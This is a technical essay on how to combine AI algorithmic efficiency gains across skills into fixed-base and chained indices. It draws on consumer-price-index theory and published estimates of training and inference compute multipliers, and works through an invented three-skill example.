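# Fixed-base and chained indices of algorithmic efficiency gains across AI skills

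## Compute multipliers, baskets and shares

An algorithmic efficiency gain occurs when better methods, rather than more or faster chips, reduce the computation an AI system needs to reach a given level of performance. AI researchers call this computation "compute" and usually count it in floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Better methods include better neural network designs and training procedures, and many researchers also count better training data. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, instead uses the term "software progress", on the grounds that better data may account for most of the gain.

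Algorithmic efficiency gains differ across skills, which are kinds of performance that researchers measure separately, such as predicting text or solving reasoning problems. Combining these gains into one figure requires a weighted average. A fixed-base index uses the weights from one chosen date for every comparison. A chained index compares neighbouring dates, updating the weights each time, and multiplies the results together. Economists faced this choice in the nineteenth century when they tried to measure how much prices in general had risen, and most of the theory of such indices comes from them.

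### The gain for one skill

For a single skill the measure is a ratio. Fix a level of performance, find the compute that the old algorithms need to reach it, and divide by the compute that the new algorithms need:

*compute multiplier = compute needed with the old algorithms ÷ compute needed with the new algorithms*

A multiplier of 4 means the new algorithms do the same job with a quarter of the compute. Similarly, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

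*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) introduced this measure to the study of neural networks. Its baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right category for 79.1 percent of images on the standard test, ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each matched that score, and counted the operations this took by multiplying operations per image by images per pass through the data and by the number of passes. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

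The 44-fold gain depends heavily on the accuracy level that Hernandez and Brown fixed. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, so nearly a third of its compute went on the last 0.3 points. They calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped at pass 62. They list this as a limitation and saw no simple way to remove it.

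Researchers can also measure a compute multiplier at the new level of performance, whereas Hernandez and Brown measured theirs at the old one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did so for techniques that developers add after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They measured how well a model trained with compute C performed before and after adding the technique, then estimated the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance. They call the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a short essay, points out that people often conflate the two measurements, that they may well give different numbers, and that there is little experimental evidence on how much they differ.

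Multipliers measured at different levels would agree if new algorithms saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. Because the savings can vary, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function. For each amount of compute C spent with the old algorithm, the function gives the factor by which the new algorithm could cut it without losing performance. Fixing C gives a single multiplier. Most of the small improvements they tested gave a roughly constant function, but the move from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to Transformers, the design behind today's, did not. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a loose limit on prediction error and 29 times less at a stricter one. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap at the scale of commercial systems is an extrapolation,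 but the difference between the two figures shows that a multiplier is incomplete without the level at which it was measured.

Progress can also be reported as more capability for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. Indices across skills use compute because an operation is the same unit for every skill, whereas points on a mathematics test and points on a translation test aren't comparable.

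### Effective compute

If new algorithms need a quarter of the compute, a developer can pocket the saving or can spend the old budget and get what would once have taken four times as much. The second option gives the idea of effective compute:

*effective compute = physical compute × compute multiplier*

*Compute Multipliers* (2023), a blog post by a practitioner, compares a discovery that raises efficiency by 20 percent to adding 20 percent more chips to the training fleet. The discovery is slightly better than the extra chips, because chips in a larger cluster lose time communicating with one another. In the post's example, a cluster that is 20 percent larger is only 18 percent faster. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, then effective compute doubles every year on an unchanged physical budget. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) introduce the term "effective compute" this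 way in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*.

Multiplying compute by an efficiency multiplier assumes that a multiplier measured at a modest scale still holds at the scale where the developer uses the compute. The LSTM results make this doubtful for large design changes. It also assumes that the multiplier applies to building better models as well as matching existing ones. Distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model. But according to the Epoch AI essay, it does not let the same compute produce a model better than the best existing one. A multiplier from distillation therefore overstates effective compute at the frontier.

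Hernandez and Brown gave the best-known early estimate of growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet's score fell 25-fold. They multiplied the two factors to get a 7.5-million-fold increase.

The multiplier of 25 is the weak point, because it comes from image classification, while the largest runs of the period produced systems that played Go and Dota or handled language. For machine translation, the same paper reports a multiplier of 61 over three years, which would raise the product to about 18 million. Hernandez and Brown write that it is unclear how representative the 25 is, and they suspect it is too low. No single number would have been correct, because the runs exercised several skills, each with its own multiplier.

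### Why two skills have no overall multiplier

Suppose new algorithms cut the compute needed for text prediction to a half and the compute needed for reasoning to a tenth, so the multipliers are 2 and 10. How much more efficient has AI become overall?

Suppose a laboratory uses 90 units of compute on text prediction and 10 on reasoning. With new algorithms, the same work takes 45 units and 1 unit, so the laboratory's overall multiplier is 100 ÷ 46, or about 2.2. A second laboratory uses 10 units on text prediction and 90 on reasoning. With the same change in algorithms, it needs 5 and 9 units, so its multiplier is 100 ÷ 14, or about 7.1. The multipliers differ because the laboratories divide their compute differently between the two skills, so further experiments would not reconcile them.

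Every average of the multipliers uses weights, even when it doesn't state them. The plain average weights the two skills equally and gives 6, which is the right overall multiplier for a third laboratory that splits its compute equally between the skills after the change. Without choosing weights, we can say only that the overall multiplier lies between 2 and 10. The choice of weights matters more as the gap between the skills' multipliers widens, and it would not matter if the multipliers were equal.

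A technique's compute multiplier can vary enormously between benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a model on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences improved its results on instruction-following tests as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have. On many other language tests it gave no gain. They warn that a technique with a compute multiplier of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute.

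The laboratories differ in their baskets. A basket is the list of amounts of each skill that an index holds fixed while it compares compute requirements, and the overall multiplier for a basket has the same form as the multiplier for one skill:

*overall multiplier = compute for the basket with the old algorithms ÷ compute for the basket with the new algorithms*

Amounts of skill are hard to observe, but compute shares can be used instead. A compute share is the fraction of all compute that goes to one skill at a given date. The first laboratory's shares were 90 and 10 percent before the change, and the calculation needed only those shares and the two multipliers. Its shares afterwards are 45/46 and 1/46, roughly 98 and 2 percent, even though it does exactly the same work as before. The definition of an index therefore has to specify which date's shares it uses.

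### The same problem in consumer prices

Statistical offices have faced this for as long as they have published inflation figures. Bread rises by 2 percent, rent by 10, and the cost of living has risen by some amount that depends on how much of each a household buys. The current reference work on the theory is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which the International Monetary Fund produced with five other international bodies. The translation into algorithmic efficiency goes term by term:

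| Consumer prices | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| Price of an item | Compute needed per unit of a skill |
| Quantity bought | Amount of the skill |
| Spending on the item | Compute spent on the skill |
| Expenditure share | Compute share |
| Basket of goods | Basket of skills |
| Old price ÷ new price | Compute multiplier |

In *Consumer Price Index Theory*, Diewert (2021) explains that a price index for one item is the ratio of its two prices, just as the index for one skill is its own multiplier. For many items, the oldest approach, which Joseph Lowe described in 1823, is to choose a basket and divide its cost at the later date by its cost at the earlier one. Two natural choices of basket are the purchases made at the earlier date and those made at the later date. Diewert calls the two resulting indices "equally plausible", although they generally differ.

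Statisticians divide growth in total spending by a price index to estimate growth in real consumption. Similarly, dividing growth in physical compute by an index of compute requirements gives growth in effective compute. Any error in the index carries over directly to this estimate.

Diewert opens his discussion of which average is best by quoting the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes". For example, according to the IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, an index for raising pensions can reasonably use the spending of pensioner households alone. By the same reasoning, a company that sells coding agents and a forecaster of the largest training runs don't need to use the same weights.

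The parallel is looser in some places than the table suggests. Shop prices can be observed directly, while the compute needed for a unit of reasoning ability has to come from experiments or estimates. The price of a loaf usually stays the same however many the customer buys, but compute per unit of a skill may change with scale. One large training run also improves text prediction, reasoning and many other skills at once, so dividing its compute among them requires a convention. In both fields, a comparison's accuracy depends on how well it accounts for quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied price-index methods to the dollar prices of AI services and found that they fell about 40 percent a year after adjusting for the capability of the models on sale, but hardly fell when it followed the list price of each existing model.

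All the indices that follow are multipliers, which rise as algorithms improve, whereas an index built like a price index would fall. If a basket now takes a quarter of the compute it once did, the price-style index is 0.25 and the multiplier is its reciprocal, 4. Taking the reciprocal also reverses the direction of errors. If the compute required had actually fallen to 0.20 of its original level but the index reported 0.25, the multiplier would be 4 when it should be 5. An index that textbooks on prices describe as biased upwards therefore understates gains in algorithmic efficiency.

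### A running example

The numbers below are invented. They cover three skills at three dates, and every index in the later sections uses them. Agentic work means long tasks that an AI system carries out with tools, such as writing and testing a program.

| | Text prediction | Reasoning | Agentic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, date 0 to date 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Multiplier, date 1 to date 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
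| Multiplier, date 0 to date 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Compute share at date 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Compute share at date 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Compute share at date 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

For each skill, the overall multiplier is the product of the multipliers for the two steps. This assumes that the multipliers don't depend on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues found that they do. Reasoning and agentic work both have an overall multiplier of 16, but reasoning improves at an even pace, while agentic work improves slowly in the first step and quickly in the second. This difference will matter for indices that go through the middle date instead of directly from date 0 to date 2.

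The table gives no total for compute because doubling the total would leave the shares, and therefore the indices, unchanged. To picture the baskets, suppose the developers use 100 units of compute at every date, and define one unit of each skill as the amount that one unit of compute produced at date 0. The date 0 basket is then 80 units of text prediction, 15 of reasoning and 5 of agentic work. At date 1 the amounts are 100, 120 and 40, and at date 2 they are 80, 640 and 640. Text prediction's share of compute falls from 80 percent at date 0 to 20 percent at date 2, but the developers still get 80 units of it. The rest of the compute goes to reasoning and agentic work, which need much less compute per unit than they did at date 0.

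The overall gain between date 0 and date 2 is less than 5 using the date 0 basket and more than 13 using the date 2 basket.

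## How efficiency gains and compute shares differ by skill

The multipliers in the running example are made up, but researchers have measured real ones that are just as far apart. Some are for training compute, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given score. Others are for inference price, the dollars a customer pays for inference (running a trained model) at a given score. A compute multiplier can't be read directly from a fall in price, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins.

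### Training compute for images, translation, games and text

Besides the 44-fold gain on images and the 61-fold gain on translation, Hernandez and Brown estimated gains for two games and for a second accuracy level on images:

| Task | Fall in training compute | Period | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, at AlexNet's score | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| Images, at the score of ResNet-50, a stronger network | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
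| Translation, at the score of an early neural system | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, at the score of a later system from Google | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The doubling times are easier to compare than the multipliers because the periods differ so much. At the image rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of just under 5 in three years, whereas translation improved by a factor of 61. The two game figures are the least reliable. Each compares two systems over a year or less, and Hernandez and Brown credit the gains largely to a single research group, so they warn against comparing these rates with the others.

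In image classification, training efficiency doubled every 16 months at the lower accuracy level and every 17 months at the higher one. This surprised Hernandez and Brown, who had expected the rate to depend heavily on the level chosen. They also found that the number of operations needed to run a trained image network at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years. Inference efficiency for this skill therefore doubled every 15 months, about the same pace as training efficiency. Their sample leans towards fast-moving skills, though, because they picked only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress. They thought the techniques behind the image gains might do little for some other skills, such as certain reasoning tasks.

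The standard figure for text prediction comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models. They measured performance by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely words. According to Epoch AI, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

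The 3-fold figure is less certain than it looks. Language models became larger and better designed at the same time, so Ho and colleagues had to separate the two effects statistically, and different reasonable models gave different rates. With updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still gives a central estimate of 3-fold a year, but the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The figure also can't be calculated from the gains of individual techniques, because those gains don't simply multiply and some depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the techniques they tested, they got 21.7, but all the techniques together gave 7.9.

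### What reasoning training was worth

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what the field calls reasoning models. After pre-training, these models are trained further, largely by trial and error on problems, to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the value of this further training as a separate compute multiplier for each benchmark.

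The multiplier is the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used. Epoch AI estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, that relates pre-training compute to the score on one benchmark. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. That compute is hypothetical because no one trained an ordinary model that large, and for very large multipliers there isn't enough text to train one.

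On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the multiplier for o1 over GPT-4o was about 9. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and the harder OTIS Mock AIME, and on other pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of thinking, had a multiplier four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Gains differed even between the two mathematics tests, with OpenAI's models gaining more on Mock AIME and Anthropic's models gaining more on MATH Level 5.

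Reasoning models did barely better than ordinary ones on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and on a benchmark of creative fiction, so the multiplier for skills like these is close to 1. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and a rise of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. It attributes the difference to developers' hard work on mathematics and their ability to check mathematics answers automatically, which gives a clear training signal. But it notes that reasoning models also did well on some benchmarks that don't fit this explanation, such as a visual one and a test of open-ended answers.

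Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives the explanation some support, although it compares scores rather than compute. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. Performance was still uneven across skills in September 2026, when Epoch AI rated GPT-6 Astra the best model in mathematics but placed it behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*).

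An index of training compute that uses the full multiplier of 9 or 10 credits training with a gain that came partly from extra compute at inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and switching on its extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI estimates that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. On the other hand, the multiplier could be too low, because other improvements to pre-training may have distorted the fitted curve. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain but still thinks they are fairly strong evidence of a very large gain on some benchmarks.

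*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also raises a more basic objection, that reasoning training and training on human preferences are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This is right for skills that ordinary pre-training hardly improves, where any real improvement looks like an enormous amount of compute. It is less persuasive for GPQA Diamond, where more pre-training reliably raised scores and the hypothetical model is only about ten times larger than the real one.

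### General knowledge against mathematics

The reasoning estimates rest on only a few models, whereas Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of training text, then used a regression to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its compute, release period and developer. The regression shows how much a tenfold increase in compute raises the score, so the effect of a later release can also be stated as an amount of compute. Being released in the last period instead of the first raised the score as much as 7.5 times more compute would. On MATH Level 5, the equivalent was 11 times more compute.

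Mathematics gained about 50% more than general knowledge (11 versus 7.5), a small difference compared with the 1-to-100 range for reasoning training. One reason is that these two figures include only progress that all developers share. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers are up to 61 times more efficient with compute than others. Even among models from one developer and period, the 90th percentile is 41 times more efficient than the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times on MATH Level 5. They suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. Another reason is that the data end in early 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

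The same dataset shows a much larger gain when one tracks the most efficient models instead of the average. The compute of the smallest model to reach a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when the sample includes small developers. Anyone using an MMLU-Pro multiplier in an index has to decide whether it should describe typical practice or the best case.

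### Gains at different levels of one score

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also follows the most efficient model at each level. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a level falls once some model has reached it. It includes gains from distillation, so it can be faster than progress at the frontier.

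Efficiency gains can depend more on the score level than on the skill. The author tracked the least compute used to train a model to each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. This compute fell 8.6-fold a year for a score of 20, 210-fold for 25, 16.5-fold for 40, and about 30,000-fold for 45.

Part of the 30,000-fold figure comes from a coincidence of release dates. xAI's Grok 3, trained with a huge amount of compute, was the first model in the dataset to score 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later with a similar score and far less compute, and the trend line begins with that drop. But the author found that the trend stays very steep without Grok 3, at about 3,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader argued that two such compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B,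 accounted for the whole result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the headline figure fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16. The reader conceded the point but still thought this was a large change from removing two models, which seems right.

The headline figure is itself an index, because the author had to combine the levels. The data for twelve levels give the following averages:

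- the median of the yearly falls is 16-fold;
- a geometric mean with equal weights, which averages the logarithms, gives about 30-fold;
- a geometric mean with the author's own subjective weights gives 57-fold;
- an arithmetic mean with the same weights gives about 3,600-fold, nearly all of it from the single level at 45.

The author's overall estimate of the efficiency gain is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. It also draws on other studies, and seems a better guide than any of the four averages.

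The index also has to weight its ten benchmarks, and it weights them equally whatever they test. The author points out that several test agentic work, which almost nobody trained models for two years earlier. Older models therefore score badly on them, and recent models look more efficient than they would on tests from 2023. The author accepts this, reasoning that the new tasks are the ones people now care about.

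### What it costs to run a model at a given score

Inference prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they too fall at very different speeds for different skills. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI collected companies' prices per million tokens and matched them to scores on six benchmarks. They took each record score on a benchmark as a threshold, tracked the price of the cheapest model at or above it, and fitted a trend. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the threshold, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold when they used only data from January 2024 onwards.

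Their data allow a comparison across skills from one starting point. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. By the end of October 2024, the cheapest models that matched its scores cost much less:

| Benchmark | Skill | Cheapest price at GPT-4's score | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | $2.19 | 17-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | $0.13 | about 290-fold |
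| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | $0.10 | 375-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference between chatbots | $0.07 | about 540-fold |

Some of the gap comes from GPT-4's uneven performance. It scored 86 percent on MMLU, which few cheap models could match in 2024, but only 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets about 25. The gap also depends on when the index ends. It was wide in October 2024 but modest by February 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4 on MMLU for $0.18 and the fall in price for general knowledge jumped from 17-fold to about 210-fold.

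Price per token doesn't reflect the fact that newer models use more tokens, which matters a great deal for reasoning. Cottier and colleagues left reasoning models out for this reason. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) included them by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its token prices, which gives the cost of doing the whole benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The average rate was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, but that estimate is based on only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond, and has far wider error bars.

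The rate of decline also differs by performance level. Cost fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason. Their rates are well below those of Cottier and colleagues, which they attribute to the extra tokens, a later starting date and many more models per benchmark. Epoch AI compared token prices with the cost of whole evaluations and found that both fell at similar rates, with the largest discrepancy being 200-fold against 400-fold a year.

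Costs may fall faster on harder programming tasks. According to *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, the cost of reaching a given score on the coding benchmarks WeirdML and Aider Polyglot halves about every two months, a 64-fold drop per year. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached its WeirdML score at a cost of about $0.60, and a later open model matched that score for about $0.0014.

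None of these price falls is a compute multiplier. To get closer to one, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone may download and run these, so competition keeps their prices near cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. This equals the figure for text prediction, but it measures the compute needed to run a model, over a different period and on different tests, so we can conclude little from the match.

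### Compute shares at inference

Compute shares, which serve as the index's weights, are fairly easy to calculate for inference. Each request uses its own tokens, so a provider can sort requests by skill and add up the compute for each group.

A skill's share of compute can differ greatly from its share of requests. Suppose a provider answers 100 requests, of which 90 are ordinary questions that take one unit of compute each and 10 need extended thinking and take 15 units each, in line with the 10-fold to 20-fold increase that Epoch AI measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary questions use 90 units and reasoning uses 150, so reasoning makes up 10 percent of the requests but 62.5 percent of the compute. If the provider weighted by requests instead of compute, a large gain in reasoning would barely change its index.

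Sorting tokens by skill still takes some judgement, because an agent that repairs a program also reasons about it and predicts text at every step. Tokens from a large model also take more compute than tokens from a small one, so a provider that runs several models has to count operations instead, or use cost as a proxy. These are ordinary classification problems, which statistical offices also face when a shop sells a meal and a drink for one price.

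### One training run, many skills

Training compute is harder to divide among skills, because one run improves many skills at once and no record can show which operations went to which skill. Economists call this a joint cost. Their usual example is sheep, which produce both wool and mutton, so a farmer cannot tell how much of the feed went into the wool.

Mertens and colleagues avoid having to divide a training run among benchmarks by assigning each model's full training compute to each one. The 7.5 for MMLU-Pro and the 11 for MATH Level 5 come from separate regressions and can be interpreted independently. But the compute totals can't be converted directly into shares, because adding them would count the same run twice. Shares that sum to 100 percent require a rule for dividing the run.

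A small case shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pre-training, which serves both text prediction and reasoning, and then 20 units on a reasoning stage, which serves only reasoning. The proportion is roughly realistic: Epoch AI thinks that the reasoning models it studied most likely took under 20 percent more compute than their ordinary counterparts. The 20 units clearly belong to reasoning. The 100 shared units could go entirely to text prediction, on the view that reasoning only causes the extra cost. They could be split in half. Or they could follow later use, and if customers spend 30 percent of inference compute on text prediction and 70 percent on reasoning, the shared units divide 30 to 70. Now let better algorithms improve text prediction 2-fold and reasoning 10-fold, the multipliers of the two laboratories in the previous section:

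| Rule for the 100 shared units | Share of text prediction | Share of reasoning | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to text prediction | 83% | 17% | 2.3 |
| Half to each | 42% | 58% | 3.75 |
| By later use, 30 to 70 | 25% | 75% | 5 |

In the middle row, text prediction has 50 units and reasoning has 70. The new algorithms reduce these to 25 and 7, a total of 32, so the overall multiplier is 120 ÷ 32 = 3.75. Although the developer, the run and the gains are the same in every row, the overall multiplier more than doubles from the first rule to the last.

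Two of the three results are also impossible for a real run. Matching the old model's text prediction alone takes 50 units with the new algorithms, so matching it on both skills takes at least 50. The saving on the whole package is at most 120 ÷ 50, or 2.4. The second and third rules give larger savings because they treat the shared stage as if the developer could run each skill's part of it separately.

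One could drop the rules and ask how much compute a new run needs to match the old model on every skill at once. This question has a single answer, but the skill that improved least largely determines it, so a forecaster interested in reasoning would learn little from it. The other rules describe how much each skill matters to the developer or its customers, which is a reasonable basis for weights as long as nobody reads the result as the compute a run needs. Assigning the shared stage's compute to text prediction seems the best default for an index of training compute. It stays within the limit in this case, and it uses the one quantity a developer can observe, the extra compute for the extra skill. Its drawback is that pre-training dominates the weights whatever people use the model for.

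### The move towards reasoning and agentic work

A growing part of training goes into stages aimed at particular skills, which makes some of the compute easier to assign to a skill. However, developers rarely publish the amounts. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on the compute used after pre-training to estimate a growth trend. For the same reason, its table of estimates gives yearly rates for gains from pre-training but has little for the later stages beyond individual techniques and an unexplained guess.

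The best dated series on the mix is indirect and concerns inference. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running the leading models on the same benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. That cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of any fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold. They attribute the rise to larger models and heavier reasoning. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per run, compared with much less on Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, may have improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of running the model.

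The series tracks the cost of a benchmark run but doesn't measure how many people use these models for which tasks. If customers had kept using cheap models for most of their work, the shares of total compute could have changed much less than the cost of the best model.

Reasoning training most likely added less than a fifth to the training compute of the models that followed o1. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* treats xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as an exception among models of the time because it used a great deal of compute after pre-training. GPT-5, released a month later, took less total training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model, Epoch AI reported in September 2025. Epoch AI expected total training compute to rise again with GPT-6. By early 2026, OpenAI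 and Anthropic were also spending billions of dollars on training data, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and is scored on success.

These points suggest that compute has moved towards reasoning and agentic work, as in the running example. They can't confirm that it moved as fast as in the example, where agentic work goes from 5 to 40 percent of compute over two steps. With a slower shift, an efficiency index would give more similar results under old and new weights.

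## Fixed baskets and substitution bias

An old-basket index and a new-basket index use the same skill multipliers and differ only in the date of their compute shares. Both formulas come from adding up the compute that a basket needs, but they look different because the shares at the two dates describe compute spent with different algorithms.

### From total compute to two formulas

In the running example, the date 0 basket of 80 units of text prediction, 15 of reasoning and 5 of agentic work took 100 units of compute. With the date 2 algorithms it takes 80 ÷ 4 + 15 ÷ 16 + 5 ÷ 16 = 21.25 units. The overall multiplier is 100 ÷ 21.25, or about 4.7.

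Each term in that sum is the old compute for a skill divided by the skill's multiplier. Dividing everything by the total of 100 turns the old compute into old shares:

*old-basket multiplier = 1 ÷ sum of (old share ÷ multiplier)*

The new-basket index runs the calculation in the other direction. The date 2 basket of 80, 640 and 640 units takes 100 units of compute with the date 2 algorithms and would have needed 1,360 with those of date 0. The multiplier is 1,360 ÷ 100, or 13.6. Here each term is the new compute for a skill times its multiplier, so the formula in shares is:

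*new-basket multiplier = sum of (new share × multiplier)*

With the running example's shares, this is 0.20 × 4 + 0.40 × 16 + 0.40 × 16 = 13.6.

The new-basket formula is an ordinary weighted average. The old-basket formula is a harmonic average, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, which small multipliers pull down strongly. The IMF's *Basic Index Number Theory*, a chapter of its manual on producer prices, derives the same two formulas for prices, but there the old basket gives the ordinary average and the new basket gives the harmonic one, because a price index is the reciprocal of a multiplier.

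The two indices can therefore disagree even when the shares never change. The same share of compute produces 16 times as much reasoning at date 2 as at date 0, which changes the basket substantially. Had the shares in the running example stayed at 80, 15 and 5 percent, the new-basket multiplier would have been 0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × 16 = 6.4, still well above 4.7.

The old-basket index is easier to produce because a developer can record its shares once and update the index whenever someone measures new multipliers. Statistical offices have favoured old baskets for the same reason, since data on current purchases arrive late. A new-basket index needs fresh shares at every date, as well as an estimate of the compute the old algorithms would have needed to produce amounts that nobody produced with them. In the example, that means 640 units of reasoning from algorithms that had only ever produced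 15. If compute per unit depends on scale, as it did in the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers, the 13.6 rests on an extrapolation.

### The bounds of Konüs

Once reasoning takes much less compute, developers use more of it than they did at date 0. The old-basket index leaves out the benefit they get from doing so, an error economists call substitution bias. The US consumer price index was long an old-basket index, and Mount (1997) explains in *Re-examining the Cost-of-Living Index and the Biases of Price Indices* that it tended to overstate rises in the cost of living for this reason. In an efficiency index, the same bias understates the gain.

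To speak of an error, one needs a definition of the right answer. The Russian economist Alexander Konüs supplied one in 1924, and Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, sets out the modern version. Instead of holding the basket fixed, Konüs held fixed the benefit that a household gets from it. In the case of AI, call this benefit value: whatever a developer is trying to get out of its mix of skills, such as revenue or usefulness to customers. Then:

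*true gain = least compute that reaches a given value with the old algorithms ÷ least compute that reaches it with the new ones*

Konüs's theorem places the true gain between the two basket indices:

*old-basket multiplier ≤ true gain ≤ new-basket multiplier*

It needs three assumptions. The objective must be constant, so that the same mix of skills is worth the same at both dates. The developer must get as much value as it can from its compute at each date. And value must be homogeneous of degree one, so that doubling the amount of every skill doubles the value.

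Because the developer chose optimally, its 100 units at date 0 were the least compute that could reach the date 0 value. With date 2 algorithms, it could reach that value again by reproducing the old basket, which takes 21.25 units. A mix with less text prediction and more reasoning might take even less. The true gain is therefore at least 100 ÷ 21.25, or about 4.7.

The upper bound uses the date 2 value, which the developer reached with 100 units of compute. With date 0 algorithms, the date 2 basket would have needed 1,360 units. A developer limited to those algorithms would probably not have chosen a basket with so much reasoning in it, and another basket of the same value may have needed less compute. The least compute needed to reach the date 2 value with date 0 algorithms is therefore at most 1,360 units, so the true gain is at most 13.6.

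The bounds so far apply to two different gains, one measured at the date 0 value and one at the date 2 value. If value is homogeneous, so that doubling every skill doubles the value, the least compute needed to reach any value is proportional to that value. The value then cancels out of the ratio that defines the gain, so the true gain is the same at every level and lies between 4.7 and 13.6.

Without homogeneity, each bound still holds for the gain measured at its own basket's value. Konüs also proved a weaker result, that the true gain lies between the two indices when measured at the value of some basket on the straight line between the old and new ones. But without homogeneity, the old-basket multiplier may be the larger of the two indices.

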